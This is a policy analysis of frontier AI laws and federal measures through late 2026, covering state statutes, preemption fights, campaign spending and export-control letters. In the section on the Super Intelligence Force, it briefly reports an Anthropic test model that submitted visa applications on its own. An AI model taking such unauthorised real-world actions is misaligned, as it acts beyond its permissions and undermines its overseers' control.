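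### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act also became weaker before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of it with text close to California's SB 53. The amended Act drops the ban on release and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It is still stricter than SB 53 because it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee large developers.

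Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Auditors must have access to all the necessary materials, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). But the audits cover compliance with the law's framework requirements, which leave most of the substance to the developer, so a company with an unambitious framework could pass every year.

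Otherwise SB 315 is similar to the other two laws. It has a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, as Particle News reported when the bill passed, and the same maximum fines as New York's law. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law's definitions closely follow California's and New York's. If Illinois also adopted California's narrow definition of an incident, another attack like the one on Hugging Face could go unreported there too, despite the shorter deadline.

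The similarity makes the laws easier to comply with. Legislators estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so a developer has good reason to use one set of procedures for the whole country. That could give the US something close to a national standard, unless Congress overrides the state laws.

### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

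South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it deals with sensitive uses of AI, such as health care and hiring, and with labels on AI-generated content. Developers of models above a compute threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations, must also identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for handling safety incidents. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate and order a company to correct a breach, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

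Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion law in May 2025 that has no fines. The law asks companies to cooperate with the government's AI policy, and it lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance. Japanese companies often follow official guidance even when they don't have to. It's harder to predict whether an American frontier developer would follow guidance that was expensive to follow.

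The UK has no statute aimed at frontier models. Before the 2024 election the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but by the start of 2026 its government had not introduced a bill. Data protection, consumer and competition law apply to AI companies as they do to other companies. The AI Security Institute, a government body, has some of the strongest technical expertise of any public authority, but it tests models by agreement with their developers and can't compel them to give it access or delay a release.

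| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Enforcer | Largest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation; for the upper tier, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
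| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports, incident reports in 15 days; for large developers, a public framework | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Much the same, with incident reports in 72 hours | Attorney general, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
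| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Much the same, with incident reports in 72 hours and yearly audits from 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea AI Basic Act (since January 2026) | AI businesses, with a safety rule above 10^26 operations | Risk reduction and incident handling | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
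| Japan AI promotion law (since 2025) | AI businesses in general | Cooperation with government policy | None with power to fine | None |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute | Voluntary testing | Existing regulators, under general law | Depends on the general law |

The penalties differ far more than the duties do. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.005% of that revenue, and the EU's maximum is 600 times as much. California could seek several penalties at once, but it would need 600 at the maximum amount to match the EU's.

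### What the laws have achieved so far

Nobody has published an evaluation of whether any of these laws has made frontier AI safer. Such an evaluation would be early, since California's law has applied for eleven months and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for four.

There is no public count of incident reports. California must publish anonymised annual summaries of reports from developers and whistleblowers, but only from 2027, as the security company ObjectSecurity notes. In the EU, developers report serious incidents to the AI Office under confidentiality rules. As of early December 2026, there was no public record of a fine on a frontier developer under any of these laws. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but no court has decided the case.

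Some evidence suggests that companies have changed their conduct, though much of it concerns documents. Anthropic, for example, published a framework specifically for SB 53 in December 2025, just before the law took effect. But many developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so it is hard to tell how much the law added. Anthropic's agreement to give the EU access to Mythos is somewhat better evidence, because it came less than two months before the Commission could have compelled the company to do so. The approaching deadline may have contributed to the decision, although the EU had also been pressing the company for months.

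In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Because SB 53 makes frameworks binding, the attorney general can take such a dispute to court, where previously it would have been only an argument about whether a company had kept its word. But the law also gives developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, because vague commitments are harder to break.

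The incidents of mid-2026 don't show whether the laws work. The laws didn't prevent them, even though SB 53 was in force and the EU's duties had begun to apply. But the Commission couldn't enforce those duties until August, and nobody knows how many other incidents companies avoided because they had to write down their risks. To find out, an evaluator would need incident records from before and after each law took effect, including records of incidents that hurt nobody. California's first summaries won't provide these records, because developers don't have to report incidents that hurt nobody unless they involve the kind of deception SB 53 defines.

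## What has kept national legislatures from acting?

The US Congress has passed no statute that sets safety duties for frontier developers, although its members have worked on the subject since at least 2023. That year Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI with executives, researchers and advocates. The forums led to a policy roadmap in 2024, but no comprehensive law. By September 2026 Congress had several bipartisan safety bills, but none had enough support to reach a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

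A dispute over what a federal law should do to existing state laws has been the most visibly damaging obstacle. Ignorance of the risks is no longer a very good explanation for inaction.

### Federal law and state law

A valid federal statute overrides conflicting state laws, which is called preemption. Congress can set a floor, which lets states impose stricter requirements, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Nearly all of the debate over AI preemption is about ceilings.

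In May 2025, the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill offered no federal safety rules in their place. Senators shortened the moratorium to five years and applied it only to states that wanted part of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure and broadband, as The Markup (2025) reported. On 1 July, they still voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas and once Trump's press secretary, celebrated the result as a victory over the technology companies. Republican leaders tried to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill that autumn, but gave up in early December.

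Trump then tried to preempt state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge those laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened those states with the loss of some broadband money. But a president can't preempt a state law by order, so the task force has to convince a judge that the law conflicts with an existing federal law or the Constitution, for example because it burdens trade between states. The trade argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California pig-welfare law even though its costs fell mostly on farmers in other states. The order doesn't seem to have deterred states much. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois enacted its own frontier AI law seven months later.

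The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan in June 2026, was a more serious offer because it included federal duties. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on the use of AI. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version. Roll Call noted that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

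House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but listed opponents in industry, civil society and the labour movement. Some safety groups suspected the preemption would reach further than its sponsors intended. This is a fair worry, because development is hard to separate from use. For example, a state law against chatbots that encourage self-harm regulates use, but a developer may have to train the model differently to comply.

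The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, had a narrower preemption clause, though its sponsors still wanted uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A November revision narrowed the clause further by keeping state laws that are stronger than the federal one. That answers the main objection from safety groups, but it leaves the sponsors with less to offer the many companies and Republicans who want a federal statute mainly for relief from state law.

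### One national market, or states as first movers

The best argument for a single national rule is partly democratic. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country and can't cheaply build another for California. The strictest large state can therefore set the rule for everybody, including people in Texas and Ohio who have no vote in California. Separate rules also cost small companies more, relative to their size, because every company needs a lawyer to read them. Only the federal government has intelligence agencies that can judge some of the threats.

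The three state laws on frontier models, however, hardly form a patchwork, because they are very similar and their heaviest duties fall only on large developers. The complaint about a patchwork makes more sense for the 100 or so other AI measures that states adopted in 2025, on subjects such as hiring, chatbots and faked images. A bill could preempt some of those without touching the frontier laws, but its sponsors would need different arguments for each subject.

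Defenders of state regulation point out that states acted while Congress didn't. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, and by 2018 every state had one. Congress still hasn't passed a general version. If it had banned such state laws in 2003 while it worked on a national standard, Americans might have spent two decades with neither. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would similarly turn a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling.

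The draft's three-year limit was meant to calm this fear, but temporary preemption tends to outlast its deadline. In 1998 Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Companies that have arranged their business around a ban will lobby to keep it, while the states lose the officials and experience they would need to resume regulating.

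Car emissions law offers one model for a compromise. Since 1967, federal law has allowed California to seek permission to set stricter standards than the national ones, and other states can later copy them. An AI statute could similarly set a national minimum and allow one or two states to go beyond it. This would limit the number of different rules, but the federal official who grants permission could refuse it for political reasons.

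### What happens if a court strikes half the law

Even people who would accept preemption in exchange for strong federal duties have to worry that a court could strike down the duties and leave the preemption in place. That depends on severability, which is whether the rest of a statute survives when a court strikes down one part.

Congress could require developers to publish safety frameworks and bar states from requiring the same. A developer might then sue, arguing that the requirement compels speech and so violates the First Amendment. If the developer won, the court would have to decide what to do with the rest of the statute. American courts usually presume that they should remove the invalid part and leave everything else. The developer would then have no federal duty to publish a framework and states couldn't impose one, so Congress would have accidentally created the kind of moratorium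 that the Senate rejected by 99 to 1.

Courts could strike down the disclosure duties in a federal AI law and leave its preemption of state laws in place, though this risk is easy to exaggerate. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they handle hate speech and misinformation. But reports on whether a model can help someone build a weapon are less a matter of opinion, and courts are generally more tolerant of duties to disclose plain facts about a product. A judge might also conclude that Congress would never have agreed to preemption without the duties, and strike down both. That is less likely if the law includes a clause, as many bills do, telling courts to save whatever they can.

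Congress could solve the problem by adding one sentence to the statute, so that it displaces a state duty only while the corresponding federal duty is in force. The state duty would then apply if a court blocked the federal one, whether by temporary order or final ruling, and preemption would not start 18 months before the federal rules do. Supporters of federal standards would give up almost nothing by accepting this fix, so it is a useful test of whether a bill's backers want one national rule or no rule.

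### Which committee, and which department

Most bills in Congress go first to a committee. Its chair largely decides whether a bill gets a hearing and a markup, the session in which members amend the bill and vote on it. AI affects so many subjects that half a dozen Senate committees can claim jurisdiction over part of it, including Commerce, Judiciary, Homeland Security and Armed Services.

The bills reflect this division. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would give responsibility to the Commerce Department, which Trahan prefers because the work would happen in public view and not inside the national security agencies. A bill from Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run a testing programme, and one from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Roll Call lists all three. The choice of department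 also affects which congressional committees will oversee the work for years, so members have reasons to prefer their own bill that have little to do with safety.

A single committee can also hold up legislation. In late September, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of Senate Commerce, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat negotiating with him, said their talks had stalled and the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated because he wanted to move but had no bipartisan agreement (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wasn't part of the talks and opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak.

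Some senators want a new committee on AI. In September, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026). On 19 November, during the contest for majority leader, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed something similar in a letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. He asked for a committee with the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep up with AI, working alongside the existing committees (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

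Cruz and others object to the idea, and there are decent reasons to hesitate. A new committee needs members, staff and rules before it can start work, and it adds another group that expects to be consulted. Select committees also often can't send bills to the floor. The House select committee on climate change, which ran from 2007 to 2011, could hold hearings but not write legislation. But a Senate select committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976 produced much of the evidence behind the surveillance law of 1978. A similar committee could be valuable on AI, because Congress depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. If it only complements the existing committees, though, as Hickenlooper suggests, it wouldn't stop one of them from holding up a bill.

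### Campaign money

The AI industry began spending heavily on federal elections in the 2026 cycle. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). By April 2026, the group and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

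A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That included $20 million from Anthropic. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic doesn't allow its money to be spent on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million.

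The two networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. Both support some safeguards, and CNBC found that they differ most on preemption. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who helped write New York's RAISE Act, but now says it supports the act.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the count Stan cites. Larger totals usually include spending by another industry. For example, the $250 million headline figure in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) includes $170 million from cryptocurrency groups.

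Sledge's analysis of federal filings found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, of which $21.3 million went to a single race, for or against Bores, who was seeking a House seat in Manhattan. (Stan's figures for that race come to about $23 million.) Bores lost, but the result is hard to count as a victory for the industry. Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, was already the favourite and had $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to Fortune (2026). Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat would have gone to a supporter of regulation either way.

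The general election was worse for the industry. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate election, and she lost. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side backed by crypto or AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with results by the next morning. These losses are weak evidence about AI, though, because it was a bad year for Republicans. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those the safety-minded network supported.

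Win rates can also overstate the effect of spending. The crypto industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which it backed a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. Such spending can buy goodwill from candidates who would have won anyway, and it makes the group look powerful.

That reputation may matter more than any single race. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Molly White, who tracks this spending, told NPR the super PACs want to send a message to other candidates and would use their victories as a threat. This effect is very hard to measure because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to sponsor out of fear. But members of both parties introduced or drafted several frontier AI bills in the months after the attack on Bores.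 In October, even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Lobbying gets less attention than campaign spending but may have more influence on the details of bills. OpenAI reported $1.76 million in federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as the year before. That is a small fraction of the campaign budgets, but lobbyists work on definitions and exemptions, which few voters read. Overall, money has probably weakened and delayed bills more than it has prevented a law that Congress was otherwise ready to pass.

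### Competition with China

House Speaker Mike Johnson gave the most common argument against regulation at a press conference on 15 September. He said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on development would make the United States "lose our edge to China". The concern about China has some force, because if American developers lead by only a few months, a rule that delays them by a few months could erase that lead, and an American statute would not slow Chinese laboratories.

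But Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, and most of the bills before Congress aren't moratoria. Reporting a break-in within 72 hours takes a few employees and doesn't delay training. Some safety rules could even help the United States compete. If Chinese intelligence can steal a model's weights, an American lead in building models is worth much less, so a law requiring better security would protect that lead. China also regulates its own companies, which must register many public generative AI services with the government. Much of that regulation is about political content, so it offers little guidance on how either country should handle catastrophic risk, but it does weaken the idea that any regulation means losing the competition.

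Many Democrats accept that the United States is in an AI race with China but reject the conclusion that it should therefore hold off on regulation. According to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026), Hickenlooper wants to compete with China while regulating frontier models the way nuclear weapons and airplanes are regulated. Senator Adam Schiff, whose state is home to most of the companies building these models, takes a similar position in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He calls for mandatory independent monitors inside AI companies and also says the country must not cede ground to China.

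The two sides disagree most about measures that would slow development, such as long safety tests before release or limits on automated AI research. The case for those measures depends largely on how large the American lead is and whether talks with China produce limits on both sides. The China argument is a serious objection to them, but a much weaker reason to have no federal reporting duty.

### Public opinion

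Most Americans say they want AI rules. In a survey of 3,128 adults that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project in April and May 2025, 80%, including majorities of both parties, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

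These polls predate the incidents of 2026, so support may well be higher now. The headline numbers also overstate how much support the polls show for frontier AI law. Gallup's question combined safety with data security, so a respondent who cared only about privacy would have given the same answer as one who feared a loss of control. Respondents gave up nothing by favoring slower development in a survey. Neither question asked people to choose between a federal law and their state's law, the issue that stalled Congress. In the same Pew survey, about six in ten adults had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

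Broad support rarely produces a law unless legislators expect to lose votes by ignoring it. The clearest evidence that AI can move votes comes from data centres. Voters opposed them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* attributes the results to voters wanting candidates who would protect their jobs, homes and time.

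None of this requires legislators to do anything about frontier models. A senator can respond to angry residents by backing a requirement that data centres pay for their own grid connections, which Hickenlooper also supports. Voters get electricity bills every month, while a catastrophic loss of control over AI has not happened. Supporters of safety law risk seeing Congress pass a popular AI bill and decide it has done enough.

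### Britain and Canada

America's fifty states, powerful committee chairs and expensive campaigns don't fully explain the inaction, because the United Kingdom has much less of each and has also been slow to legislate. Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats in July 2024, and a government with a majority that size controls the parliamentary timetable and can usually pass what it wants. In the speech that opened the new Parliament, the government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation, but the frontier AI bill that Labour had promised still hadn't appeared by the start of 2026.

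The Guardian reported in 2025 that British ministers had delayed the AI bill partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration. They also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain. A dispute over copyright then took up much of the available attention, as the House of Lords repeatedly tried to make developers disclose which works they had used for training. Ministers began to talk of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which made it slower to write. Public opposition was not the reason for the delay. In a survey of 3,513 people by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

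In June 2022, Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in a package that also included a reform of privacy law. Critics complained that the bill left ministers to define central terms later, including which systems counted as "high-impact", and in 2023 the government proposed extensive amendments. The government had no majority, so it needed votes from another party. A committee was still working on the package in January 2025 when the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, suspended Parliament, so the bill died. His successor's AI minister, Evan Solomon, then said Canada would put less emphasis on regulation.

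Both governments tied frontier AI to an older and more contentious subject, and both became more worried about investment after the United States turned against regulation. Britain's case also suggests that removing procedural obstacles wouldn't be enough, because even a fast legislature won't pass a law that the people who control its agenda don't want.

### What changed in late 2026

In the United States, the president is the person who most needs convincing. After AI companies issued warnings about their own models in September, Trump called the issue a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Not all Republicans agreed. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican and the only senator to vote for the 2025 moratorium, rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted industry to write the first rules. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender,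 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. The day after that report, Trahan and Don Beyer led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

The companies' position has also changed. Schiff wrote that the biggest ones were "clamoring for regulation". This means a Republican can now support a safety bill without voting against the whole industry. Schiff also recognises the risk that companies will ask for rules that protect them from competitors or from state law.

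Because of the November election, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor from January 2027. Senate Democrats are already debating how to establish guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). In his letter, Hickenlooper lists third-party evaluation and clear rules for companies for the first day, and suggests considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

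But Democrats will not have the votes to do this alone. Hickenlooper expected them to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to end debate. A special budget procedure avoids that requirement, but Senate rules largely confine it to taxes and spending. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. To pass a frontier AI law in 2027, Democrats would therefore need either a sizeable group of Republicans willing to defy the president or a bill Trump would sign.

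The second seems more likely, perhaps as part of a defence or spending bill that Trump can't easily refuse. Trump would probably demand preemption in return, since he ordered officials in December 2025 to seek it from Congress. Democrats would then have to decide how much state law to give up in exchange for federal duties. They would have more bargaining power than they had in June, and many more members who campaigned against the technology companies.

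## How far can governments get without a new statute?

A government that can't pass a frontier AI law can still ask companies for promises, stretch its powers under older statutes, or sue. In 2026 the US federal government tried the first two, and California sued. The most forceful step came in June, when the Commerce Department used a letter to take a leading model away from the public shortly after its release. Most of the other federal measures were formally voluntary, though people disagree about whether companies could have refused them in practice.

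### The voluntary measures

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 came after Anthropic announced that Mythos, its new model, was unusually good at hacking. The order, which is mostly about that danger, told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking skills. It let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decide which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. An earlier plan had a 90-day review, according to an analysis on Mondaq. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

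Agencies had 60 days to design the details. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the testing framework was final but wouldn't describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Staff from the top technology companies reviewed it at the White House the next day. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the framework, who said it would cover the best American models but exempt those with downloadable weights. The exemption is reasonable while open models are less capable, but it would be a serious gap if they caught up, because nobody can recall them once their weights are released. The administration still hadn't published the framework by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts about it that outsiders didn't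 know, including which models it covers.

The accord of 29 September is broader. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it with Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, companies should control their models during both training and deployment, watching for biological and chemical risks and for models that hack into systems unprompted. An internal team and then an external auditor should check those controls, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved. Banks organise risk management in a similar way, but they also have government examiners. The accord leaves open whether these measures should eventually become law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

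On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to carry this out. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that a vice chair, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

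The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines that the Force had agreed with the six companies. By 31 December, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the deadlines is also a little odd, because the one for hiring auditors falls a month before the one for the standards that the auditors would check.

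The table compares the legal basis of the June letter to Anthropic, the only clearly compulsory measure here, with that of the others.

| Measure | Legal authority | Consequence of refusing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order on review before release (2 June) | The president's general authority; the order cites no particular statute | No penalty |
| Testing framework (August) | The June order | Not public; officials describe the framework as voluntary |
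| Accord (29 September) and auditor deadline (31 December) | None needed for a promise | No penalty |
| Super Intelligence Force (4 October) | The president's power to organise his own officials | No penalty of its own |
| Export-control letter to Anthropic (12 June) | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Civil fines; for wilful violations, up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |

The accord might gain some legal force indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, as it often has with privacy policies. But the agency would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers, which is harder when the promise is made to the president and concerns the structure of a board.

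### Does a release now need the government's approval?

Several analysts think the voluntary system is in effect a licensing system. Their case begins with a letter of 12 June, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an export licence for two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed the licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Because an online service can't easily check every user's nationality, the letter ended all public access to Fable. Two weeks later, the department let Anthropic share Mythos with a list of approved organisations and with its own foreign staff, Tech Policy Press reported. The department dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, according to Cyber Security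 News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready while those controls were still in place. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. It added that it didn't believe such a process should become the "long-term default", Stratfor reported. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Nine days later, two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of the CNBC report.

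The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The center is close to the Democrats, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. It also complains that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows how to qualify for approval. In December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

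Well-documented letters to Anthropic establish that the government blocked its models, and OpenAI's announcement, also well documented, establishes that it limited a launch when officials asked. The claim that officials choose who gets early access depends on unnamed sources, and the White House's denial seems to contradict the news report of a "green light." The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with the government or had its own worries about the model. No developer is publicly known to have released a model against officials' wishes since then, so the consequences of doing so are unknown.

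The events of June look like an informal veto, in which officials can object to a particular release and a prudent developer will listen. "Licensing" is probably too strong a word, because a licensing system requires every covered developer to apply and get a decision before release. Both documented cases also came before the August framework was finished, and there is much less public evidence about how the government has handled releases since.

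### Powers Congress has already granted

The June letter is the best available test of how far old statutes reach. According to Cyber Security News, it relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies", and on a regulation on military-intelligence uses abroad. The department regularly sends such letters to individual companies. Just Security notes that the department has used them for exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

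The legal difficulty is that customers of an AI service receive only its answers, while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the Commerce Department itself has said that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as releasing it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested getting around this by treating an answer as an export if it contains information necessary to develop another controlled item. But the letter covered the models as a whole and didn't specify any such items.

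The department may also have skipped a step, because the section it relied on concerns technologies that several agencies have identified together. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review of the letter had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). No court ruled on these questions before the department withdrew the controls. Anthropic would have had a hard time suing anyway, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual form of court review. The company would have needed to argue that the letter was unconstitutional or plainly outside the statute.

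Even if the letter was lawful, export control doesn't fit AI safety very well. It concerns foreigners, so it gives the government no direct power over an American company that uses a dangerous model in its own offices with American staff. Americans lost access to Fable only because it was hard to separate them from everyone else. A developer with a reliable nationality check could have kept serving them. The regulations also generally exempt software that anyone can already obtain freely, which would include many models with published weights.

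Within the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders first and, under stricter conditions, control the distribution of scarce materials. It also lets the government collect information about industries that matter to national defence. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used this power to require developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The act is a good basis for a reporting duty, but it is much harder to read as a power to forbid the release of a model, because Congress wrote it during the Korean War to make sure the government got the goods it needed.

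The government can also set conditions on what it buys. An agency would need little new authority to refuse any model that outsiders haven't tested. But developers that don't want federal contracts could ignore the condition. Officials can also use their buying power to weaken safety. Earlier in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military use, and several lawsuits followed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

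An administration that tried to build a permanent approval system out of these powers would have trouble defending it in court. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has required agencies to have clear permission from Congress before making decisions of great economic and political significance. In February 2026, it ruled that a 1977 emergency-powers law didn't let Trump impose tariffs. A temporary letter about two models from one company is easier to defend than a rule requiring every frontier developer to wait for approval.

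### Suing under general law

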